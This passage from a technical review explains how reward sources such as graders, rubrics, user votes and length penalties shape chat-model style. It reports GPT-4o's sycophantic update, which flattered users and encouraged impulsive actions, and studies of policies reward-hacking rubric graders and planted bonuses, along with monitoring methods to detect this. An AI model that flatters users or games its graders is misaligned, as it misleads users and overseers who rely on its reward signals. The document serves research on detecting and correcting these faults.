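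Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause of overused words because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning leads to them. That conclusion seems premature, because Llama Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning, and comparing a base model with a finished one can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of human feedback.

A third human taste is for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters reward an answer partly for how typical it is:

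> r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π₀(y) is its probability under a base model, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately, and kept only those rated equally correct. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and some of the more typical ones may simply have been clearer.

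Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives:

> π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a joke that was three times as likely as an equally good one becomes nine times as likely. The measured α can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers fitted it to average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

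A preference for familiar text strengthens whatever the base model already favours. It can explain why a chat model keeps telling the same coffee joke, but it doesn't explain well why the model uses "nuanced", a word the base model hardly used. Graders also seem to favour familiar text, so a loss of variety doesn't by itself show whether a grader or human raters caused it. A developer could have the grader rate the HelpSteer answers, fit α to its ratings, and check whether that α is higher than the one fitted to human ratings.

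### Votes from users

Users of a chat product are often judging advice about their own lives, so they are likely to reward agreement more than a hired rater or a language model grading the same conversation would. Their votes should therefore favour agreement most strongly when they describe their own plans or beliefs, and less when they ask neutral questions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that combined several changes. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT, and it also changed the handling of memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

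OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company does not say what computed that signal, so it may have been a grader, a reward model or a mixture of the two.

A small example shows how this could happen even if the primary reward never changes. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.2 off a flattering reply and the users' votes add 0.3. With 30% of the weight on votes, flattery still loses:

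> 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.05

With half the weight on votes, it wins:

> 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.05

A developer who audited only the primary reward would correctly find that it penalizes flattery, but would still have a model that flatters. The audit has to cover the combined reward as well as its parts.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy then and released the update anyway.

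The correction doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI altered the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which it says reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous model the next day. Restoring that model removed the votes, the memory changes and the fresher data at once. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, lists further changes to training techniques and system prompts. OpenAI has not published a run that left out only the votes, so its explanation is an informed judgement from people who could see the training, and outsiders can't check it.

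### Rewards for short, correct answers

Graders and human raters have mostly made answers longer. In 2026 it became common to complain that model prose had grown too dense, with dropped words, stacked nouns and odd verbs. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured this density and tested a cause that doesn't involve a grader.

The text came from 14 models. Nine were large current models (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5), and five were small open ones (the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the base, Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B). Twelve held casual conversations on ten topics with a simulated user, and the nine large ones also fixed bugs in five software projects. All 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments, for comparison with 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students.

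The researchers looked for features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading.

| Feature | Example | Where most of the large models overused it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word combinations | "reader-patience budget" | chat, coding and essays |
| A thing as the subject of a verb that normally takes a person or animal | "this asymmetry bites" | mostly all three |
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | mostly all three |
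| A relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | mostly all three |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | chat and coding |
| Long distances between related words | a subject far from its verb | chat and coding |

The last column is based on round-trip translation. A translation model turned each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which kept most of the meaning but changed the wording. If a feature became rarer after translation, the original model had used it where more ordinary phrasing was available. This addresses a problem with comparisons to human text, in which two writers may differ because they have different things to say.

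Translation also pushes any text toward common phrasing, so some drop would occur whoever wrote the original. Results from the small models help rule this out as the whole explanation. Rare word combinations fell little or not at all in text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model, but fell as much for Olmo Think as for the large models. Compared with human writing, all nine large models used more rare word combinations and more often made things the subjects of animate verbs. Most also used more stacked nouns, longer distances and more clauses without "that" in conversation.

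Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. Making models more capable therefore does not inevitably increase density.

Clark and colleagues suspect that the density comes from RL on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and nobody has to find the text easy to read. If developers also charge the policy for length, it should learn to say the same thing in fewer tokens. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on a simple task. The model received a structured description of an event, such as a man mailing a book to some children, and had to write one sentence about it. Both "he mailed the kids a book" and "he mailed a book to the kids" are correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward was:

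> reward = correct · well-formed − λ · number of tokens

A program decided whether the sentence was correct (1 or 0) by checking that every phrase was present and in its proper role, and whether it was well-formed (1 or 0). The penalty per token, λ, was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. At the optimum, a form that saves Δ tokens gains in this way:

> new odds of the short form = old odds · exp(λ · Δ / β)

This is the earlier formula for a style bonus, with λ · Δ as the bonus. If β is 0.04, the short form saves one token, and both forms are equally common at the start, the short form would reach 56%, 68% and 92% of answers for the three penalties above zero. As in Dr. GRPO, the researchers did not divide by the standard deviation, because that would enlarge tiny differences in length.

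The experiment consisted of 24 runs of 500 steps each, with and without a KL penalty and with three random seeds per setting. Raising λ, the weight on the length penalty, made the short forms more common in new sentences, gradually with the KL penalty and rapidly without it. Without the KL penalty, every run with any length penalty ended up using the short form almost always. In the two constructions with an optional "that", the policy dropped the word more than 98% of the time. People sometimes keep it, and tend to do so when the words after it are harder to predict.

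The policy also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", although it had not trained on sentences of that kind. Only one of four unrelated constructions shifted, and only without the KL penalty. In that construction, the policy came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house".

A program computed the whole reward, so this effect did not need a grader. Clark and colleagues fairly call the experiment a proof of concept. It used a very small model and a narrow task, and it tested pairs of equivalent constructions, while the complaints about large models also concern odd verbs and stacked nouns. The experiment also does not show that the developers of the large models penalize length in this way.

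In the runs without any penalty (λ at 0 and no KL penalty), the share of short forms ended anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. Someone who saw only one of those runs might have looked for a reward that explained the habit, even though chance was enough to produce it.

A grader would probably prefer some phrasings over others of the same length, which a length penalty can't do. For example, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up" have the same number of tokens, so a length penalty doesn't favor either. If a model has shifted toward shorter forms and also toward one of two equally long ones, the penalty can't be the only cause.

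### Copied text, pretraining and standing instructions

A policy can also acquire a style by imitating another model's answers during supervised fine-tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that nearly all of Zephyr's drift toward predictable writing happened while it was learning to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations, before it was trained on graded pairs. Imitation should also carry over phrases the source model uses unusually often, which can reveal where the examples came from. A grader may have filtered those examples, however, so an early change doesn't completely rule out the grader's influence.

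If the pretraining text were responsible for the style, the base model should already have it. Juzek and Ward found that their 21 words were far less common in PubMed and arXiv abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's output. The words were not especially common in any national variety of English either, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian raters. These texts are only stand-ins for the real training data, which OpenAI has not published.

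In a more direct test from the same study, GPT-3.5's abstracts were about as predictable to Llama 2's base version as human ones, with an average surprise of 1.63 per word against 1.62. They were clearly more predictable than human ones to the chat version, at 0.89 against 1.05. Llama 2, at least, therefore seems to have acquired this style after pretraining. Lambert, who helps to train the Olmo models, shares this opinion. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he calls the usual chatbot style "almost entirely applied during post-training".

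Newer base models were trained on far more chatbot text than Llama 2 was, so a developer should repeat the test on each one. The result can also depend on the prompt, because a base model that continues an abstract normally might still write like a chatbot when it continues a chatbot transcript. In that case, later training would only have brought out a style the model had learned in pretraining.

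A prompt can change a model's style without any training. *Verbalized Sampling* measured this by asking models for five responses with their probabilities, instead of the usual one response. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. A system prompt can have effects of similar size, as the Nerdy prompt did in the creature-word case.

A tester can rule out this cause by giving every model the same instructions. Clark and colleagues did this, changing only the names of the assistant and its developer, and still found large differences between the models. But in chat and essays, Olmo Think's software replaced the researchers' system prompt with its own default, so part of the difference between Olmo Think and Olmo Instruct could come from the prompt.

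### Telling the causes apart

The table sets out what a developer should expect to see if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | When the change first appears | Prompts most affected | Typical features | After removing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | when its verdicts enter training | those it graded, and similar ones | whatever it favours more than people do | falls in a copy trained with a different grader |
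| Human labels | preference training | those that people labelled, and similar ones | length, familiar wording | remains after a change of grader, and falls when the labels are balanced |
| Users' votes | RL, after the votes join the reward | personal conversations | agreement, flattery | falls in a copy trained without the votes |
| Length penalty | RL, often on checkable tasks | those tasks, and similar constructions | missing optional words, short forms | optional words return in a copy trained without it |
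| Imitation | supervised fine-tuning | those resembling the examples | the source model's phrases | falls in a copy trained on other examples |
| Pretraining text | already in the base model | all, including plain continuation | wording common in that text | remains when only the later rewards change |
| System prompt | when the prompt changes | every conversation that uses it | whatever it asks for or implies | disappears at once, without retraining |

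In practice, causes overlap, so a single row will rarely fit perfectly. For example, votes and a grader may both reward compliments, and a model may copy its first compliments from examples that a grader chose.

With open checkpoints, an outsider can run the base model to test whether the change came from pretraining, and vary the system prompt to test whether it came from the prompt. If the developer has also released a checkpoint after every stage, the outsider can see whether the change appeared during supervised fine-tuning, preference training or RL. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used this method to track the variety of a model's answers across three lines of checkpoints named Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, as in Olmo 3. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of it during preference training with DPO. RL-Zero,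 which goes straight from the base model to RL, kept a median of 94% of the base model's variety.

This makes imitation the most likely cause for Think and suggests that the preference pairs are the cause for Instruct. Because the pairs are published, an outsider could train one copy of the model on those labelled by GPT-4.1 and another on those labelled by model size, as the study of sycophancy did, and compare how varied their answers are. The checkpoints alone would show only that DPO was responsible. Outsiders can learn even less from Llama's releases, because Meta published the base and finished models but no checkpoints between them.

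Even with an open model, the effects of different rewards can also be hard to separate when they are used in the same stage. Olmo Think had the densest prose of the small models by Clark and colleagues' measures, and its RL was heavy on checkable tasks, which fits their explanation. But Olmo 3's RL also included rewards from a grader. To separate the effects, someone would have to repeat that stage without the grader's rewards, which is possible with Olmo's published code and data but expensive.

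Only the developer of a closed model can separate a grader's effect on style from the effects of human labels, users' votes or a length penalty, because only the developer has the reward weights, the votes and the intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders could find that Opus 5.5 writes less densely than Opus 5, but they can't tell whether Anthropic changed a grader, a length penalty or the examples the model imitated.

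## Correcting a grader that rewards the wrong style

A developer who has traced a model's habit to a grader can change the grader's instructions, how its verdicts become a reward, the data that later models learn from, or the released model's system prompt. Changing the instructions or the reward can stop training from strengthening the habit. Changing the system prompt suppresses the habit only where that prompt is used.

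### Rewriting the grader's instructions

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used rubrics to make a model's prose sound less like a machine's. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on about 5,000 prompts, using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. One rubric, for a style called "Plain Narrative", has scores of one to five points each for voice, ideas and language. The criteria include short, plain sentences, physical details and restrained emotion, and clichés count as a failure.

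They also added a veto that gave a reward of zero to any rollout that praised the user's question or its own answer, the two habits that Kimi K2's rubric forbids. They added it after examining rollouts from early runs that had suspiciously high rewards, and applied it to every later rollout.

A veto is much stronger than the one-point penalty in the wine-stain rubric, which subtracts 1/13 of the maximum reward. If seven of eight rollouts open with praise and the veto sets their rewards to zero, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 whether it scored 0.3 or 0.9. The opening praise should disappear quickly, but the policy learns nothing from that group about which advice is better.

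The trained model's average score on seven tests of writing, emotional understanding and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. Huang and colleagues also report that the veto made training more stable, but give no figures.

The evidence for a plainer style consists of sample answers, and one of them is not plain. Both models were asked when in their lives they had felt most alive. The original model replied that it doesn't experience emotions as people do. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps that never happened, and wrote "My body was a symphony of ache", which is close to the showy style that nostalgebraist complained about. The rubric seems to have removed one recognisable machine style but allowed another.

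Training on the creativity and empathy rubrics alone also lowered the score on IFEval by 5.9 points and on Collie, a test of writing under constraints, by 6.0. The researchers therefore trained in stages, starting with instruction-following. The final model lost only 1.9 points on IFEval and gained 4.5 on Collie.

Later work found a more general fault, that rubrics mostly reward adding things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained policy. These models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the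 untrained one on 78.4% when they could not. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher and conciseness 2.91 points lower on seven-point scales.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest correcting the grader by adding criteria for what an answer should leave out, but they did not test this. Rubrics don't always make answers longer, however. In a small training run reported in *Autorubric*, which used criteria that experts had curated for requests with explicit instructions, the average answer shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

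Another approach keeps the criteria but makes them less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All rollouts of a prompt were graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. A template that satisfies "well-organized" then raises the score only on some steps. With half the criteria removed, the average score given by a stronger grader late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Removing 60% slightly lowered the medical score.

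If two criteria both reward liveliness, dropping each independently with a probability of one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together. But dropout can't remove a preference that affects every verdict. A grader that decides doubtful cases in favor of lively answers on all criteria will still do so on those that remain.

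*AMARIS* (2026) has a language model revise the rubric during training while a set of basic criteria stays fixed. Its instructions call for a record of lessons learned and include the illustrative example that a criterion for wit can encourage sarcasm. Such a record is useful because the next person to write a criterion for wit will probably face the same problem.

### Taking length out of the score

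A grader may prefer long answers even when it is instructed to ignore length. A developer can instead estimate how much length affects the grader's verdicts and subtract that effect.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's answers. They fitted a regression to the verdicts, which in simplified form is:

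> P(model wins) = σ(q + φ · tanh(d / s) + h)

Here q is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and h adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The difference in length is d, its standard deviation is s, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length has a smaller effect. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length.

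Suppose q is −0.2, φ is 1, h is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the predicted win rate is σ(−0.2 + 0.76) = σ(0.56), or 64%. If the two answers were the same length, it would be σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model's apparent lead came from length.

Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on the benchmark was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

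The correction also created a new way to inflate scores. A model could truncate its answers to prompts it handles badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length and restore the points. Dubois and colleagues limited this by discouraging large values of φ.

Their method corrects a model's overall win rate, but the same idea can correct the reward of each rollout. Suppose three rollouts of one prompt have the raw rewards below, and the developer subtracts a fixed amount for every word beyond 40:

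| Length | Raw reward | After subtracting 0.002 per word | After subtracting 0.004 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60 words | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 80 words | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The raw reward is highest for the longest rollout, the reward with the smaller correction is highest for the middle one, and the reward with the larger correction is highest for the shortest. The estimate of the length effect therefore determines what the policy learns. This estimate is hard to get right because longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that length affects verdicts through the amount of information in an answer, so subtracting the whole effect would penalize useful detail along with padding. The paper instead compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

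A developer with access to a reward model's internal activity can use matched pairs to correct for layout. *SteerRM* (2026) compares how a reward model processes the same answer in Markdown and in plain text. It identifies internal features that respond to the formatting and suppresses them during scoring, without retraining the model. A developer who can only send prompts to another company's grader can't do this.

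### Scoring content and style separately

A single score can hide the fact that better layout made up for worse advice. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* by calculating separate rewards for content and style from reference answers.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers. It then listed the key points for each prompt and picked out short keywords for each point, which made up about 15% of the reference. It also wrote small Python programs to check features such as length and Markdown, with a weight for each. During training, a program calculated:

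> content = average over key points of (longest shared keyword sequence / longer of the two keyword sequences)
>
> style = weighted sum of the style checks passed
>
> reward = (content + style) / 2

Suppose the reference answer about the wine stain has one key point, with the keywords "blot", "dish soap", "hydrogen peroxide", "rinse" and "dryer", in that order. The plain answer contains all five and scores 1.0 for content. The lively answer lacks "dryer" and scores 0.8, and its opening sympathy doesn't add to the score. An answer that repeats the whole sequence scores 0.5, because its keyword sequence is twice as long as the reference's.

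Without that last feature, the reward measured only the share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition, and the policy wrote very long answers to include them all. Its average score on five tests of open-ended answers fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Removing the content reward lowered the average to 18.1, while removing the style reward lowered it only to 28.3, the same average as training with GPT-4o-mini as a rubric grader.

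With the full method, answers grew longer early in training, then became shorter and levelled off, whereas with a conventional reward model they stayed long. Preparing the data cost $21.36 in calls to GPT-4o-mini, and calculating the reward made each training step less than 1% slower than a step with random rewards.

The style checks don't cover tone, however, and they use GPT-4o-mini's answers as their standard. If those answers have too many headings, the checks will reward headings. The method therefore replaces the grader's preferences with the style of the model that wrote the references. A developer can at least read and edit the references before training, which is easier than finding an unknown preference in a grader.

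### Changing the training data or the prompt

When a reward model has already learned a preference for style, the developer can retrain it with different weights on its preference pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured how each pair affected a reward model's performance on benchmarks, then gave some pairs more weight and others less based on the results. The retrained model was 14.2 percentage points more accurate on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the style of the answers favors the wrong choice, and overall accuracy did not fall. They report a corresponding gain of 13.2 points for SteerRM.

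The reweighted model did worse on a set of safety questions. The researchers traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing those pairs. An advantage of working on the data is that developers can trace a side effect to particular examples. Weights calculated for a model with nine billion parameters also worked on versions with two billion and 27 billion, so a developer could do the measurement on a small model.

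Filtering is cruder, since it deletes the examples that contain the habit, and it leaves the reward in place. Suppose a filter reduces the share of answers with a word from 20 per 1,000 to 2 per 1,000, but the reward still gives those answers a bonus equal to β. By the earlier formula, further training would raise the share to about 5.4 per 1,000. If the developer removes the reward but keeps the examples, the next model starts at 20 per 1,000 by imitating them. OpenAI was therefore right to both filter the examples and remove the reward for its creature words.

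Telling a deployed model to avoid a word, as OpenAI also did in Codex, takes effect at once and is easy to reverse. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the word can return in any product that doesn't use the instruction, and in any answers collected without it to train the next model. Both a filter and a prompt ban miss whatever the developer didn't list. If the reward favoured playful metaphors in general, removing "goblin" leaves the other metaphors in place. There seems to be no published experiment that compares filtering with a prompt ban on the same habit.

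### When a correction goes too far

Most measured cases of over-correction concern length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics with a reward from a critic, a network that predicts whether an answer will succeed. Four runs subtracted different amounts of the critic's length bias. Answers became longer or shorter depending on the amount subtracted, so training moved answer length in the direction that the remaining bias rewarded.

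Reward models can show the same reversal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that efforts to remove a preference for long answers can leave a reward model preferring short, wrong answers to correct ones. Other corrections remove the bias on average but fail where length matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study that tried to reduce the influence of length in two ways, by balancing the data and by scoring length separately. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

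*Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting one bias shifts training pressure to others, and that correcting for length is most likely to increase flattery or expressions of confidence. That is a reason to measure both after a length correction, though the increase may not occur.

Tests of a correction can encourage over-correction. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right. The developer should also test on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, and accept a correction only if the reward model does reasonably well on both sets.

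### Second graders and human readers

A second grader can show whether a policy is improving or only satisfying the first grader, unless the two graders have the same preferences. Models from one company often share pretraining text, human labels and examples written by earlier models, and any of these sources can give them all the same preference. When two graders share a preference, their agreement looks like evidence of improvement even if the policy has only learned to satisfy that preference.

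Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with two OpenAI models as graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b. They counted as errors the criteria that the training grader accepted and all three leading models rejected. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical. Both graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or were merely on the right topic. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of grading with rubrics in general. They had no training grader from another company, so they can't tell whether the cause is that difficulty or the graders' shared origin. They also studied errors about content, not style. The earlier findings about self-preference and related models are stronger evidence for shared preferences in style.

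A grader from another company is a better check. It should sometimes compare answers without the rubric, because the three leading models detected the loss of conciseness only when they graded without it.

Human readers don't share a grader's training, and they can notice faults that nobody wrote into a rubric. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety in AI agents, a rubric revised by people was generally stricter than the versions written by models. The revisers mainly corrected criteria that were vague or too easy to satisfy.

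Human comparisons are too expensive to run constantly. Comparing 400 pairs of answers gives a margin of error of about five percentage points and, at one to ten dollars per label, costs $400 to $4,000. Repeating this every 20 steps in a 600-step run would cost $12,000 to $120,000. A developer can instead use a grader from another company for the regular checks, and ask people to compare answers from the start of the run, the middle and the checkpoint intended for release. People also tend to favour longer answers, so some of the pairs should be similar in length.

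### A procedure for monitoring a run

For every rollout, the developer should save the step, the prompt, the full text, each grader's score on each criterion, and the reward before and after any correction. Without the separate scores, an auditor can't later tell which part of the reward favoured a feature.

The tracked features should include those the grader favoured in matched pairs and some that could replace them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for bold text, all of which take very little compute to count. Detecting opening compliments, self-praise and agreement with the user requires a classifier or a prompted model. The developer should record how common each feature is in all rollouts and in the highest-scoring ones.

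Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of monitoring on known biases by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers dated the start by two signals together, a growing gap between the rewards with and without the bonus and a rising share of high-scoring answers with the feature. Features that had accompanied good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start, so a check every 20 steps should catch the rise in time.

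Public benchmarks are a poor way to tell whether a grader rewards the wrong style. One policy trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without it. But the policy trained with the bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have seen an improvement.

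The training reward doesn't show when to stop training. In the medical run without dropout, Yang and colleagues found that the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while the training grader's score kept rising and reached 72%. A reasonable rule is to stop when an independent grader's score has fallen at three checks in a row, and return to the checkpoint where it was highest. The stronger grader cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader, but it scored only a test set every 20 steps.

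Mahmoud and colleagues describe a signal that needs no second grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models gave their highest scores.

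Both signals concern quality, which can keep improving while a verbal habit spreads. The developer therefore also needs to set a limit for each style feature before training. If 30% of answers contain bold text at that point, for example, the limit might be 40%.

When a feature reaches its limit, correcting the reward can also test whether the reward was the cause. The developer resumes training from the latest checkpoint in several copies and removes the suspect criterion or bonus from half of them. If the feature stops rising in those copies but keeps rising in the rest, the criterion or bonus was driving the increase. The feature may not fall after the removal, because only a KL penalty or some other part of the reward would push it back down. The developer can hold off on data filters and new system prompts until the comparison is finished.
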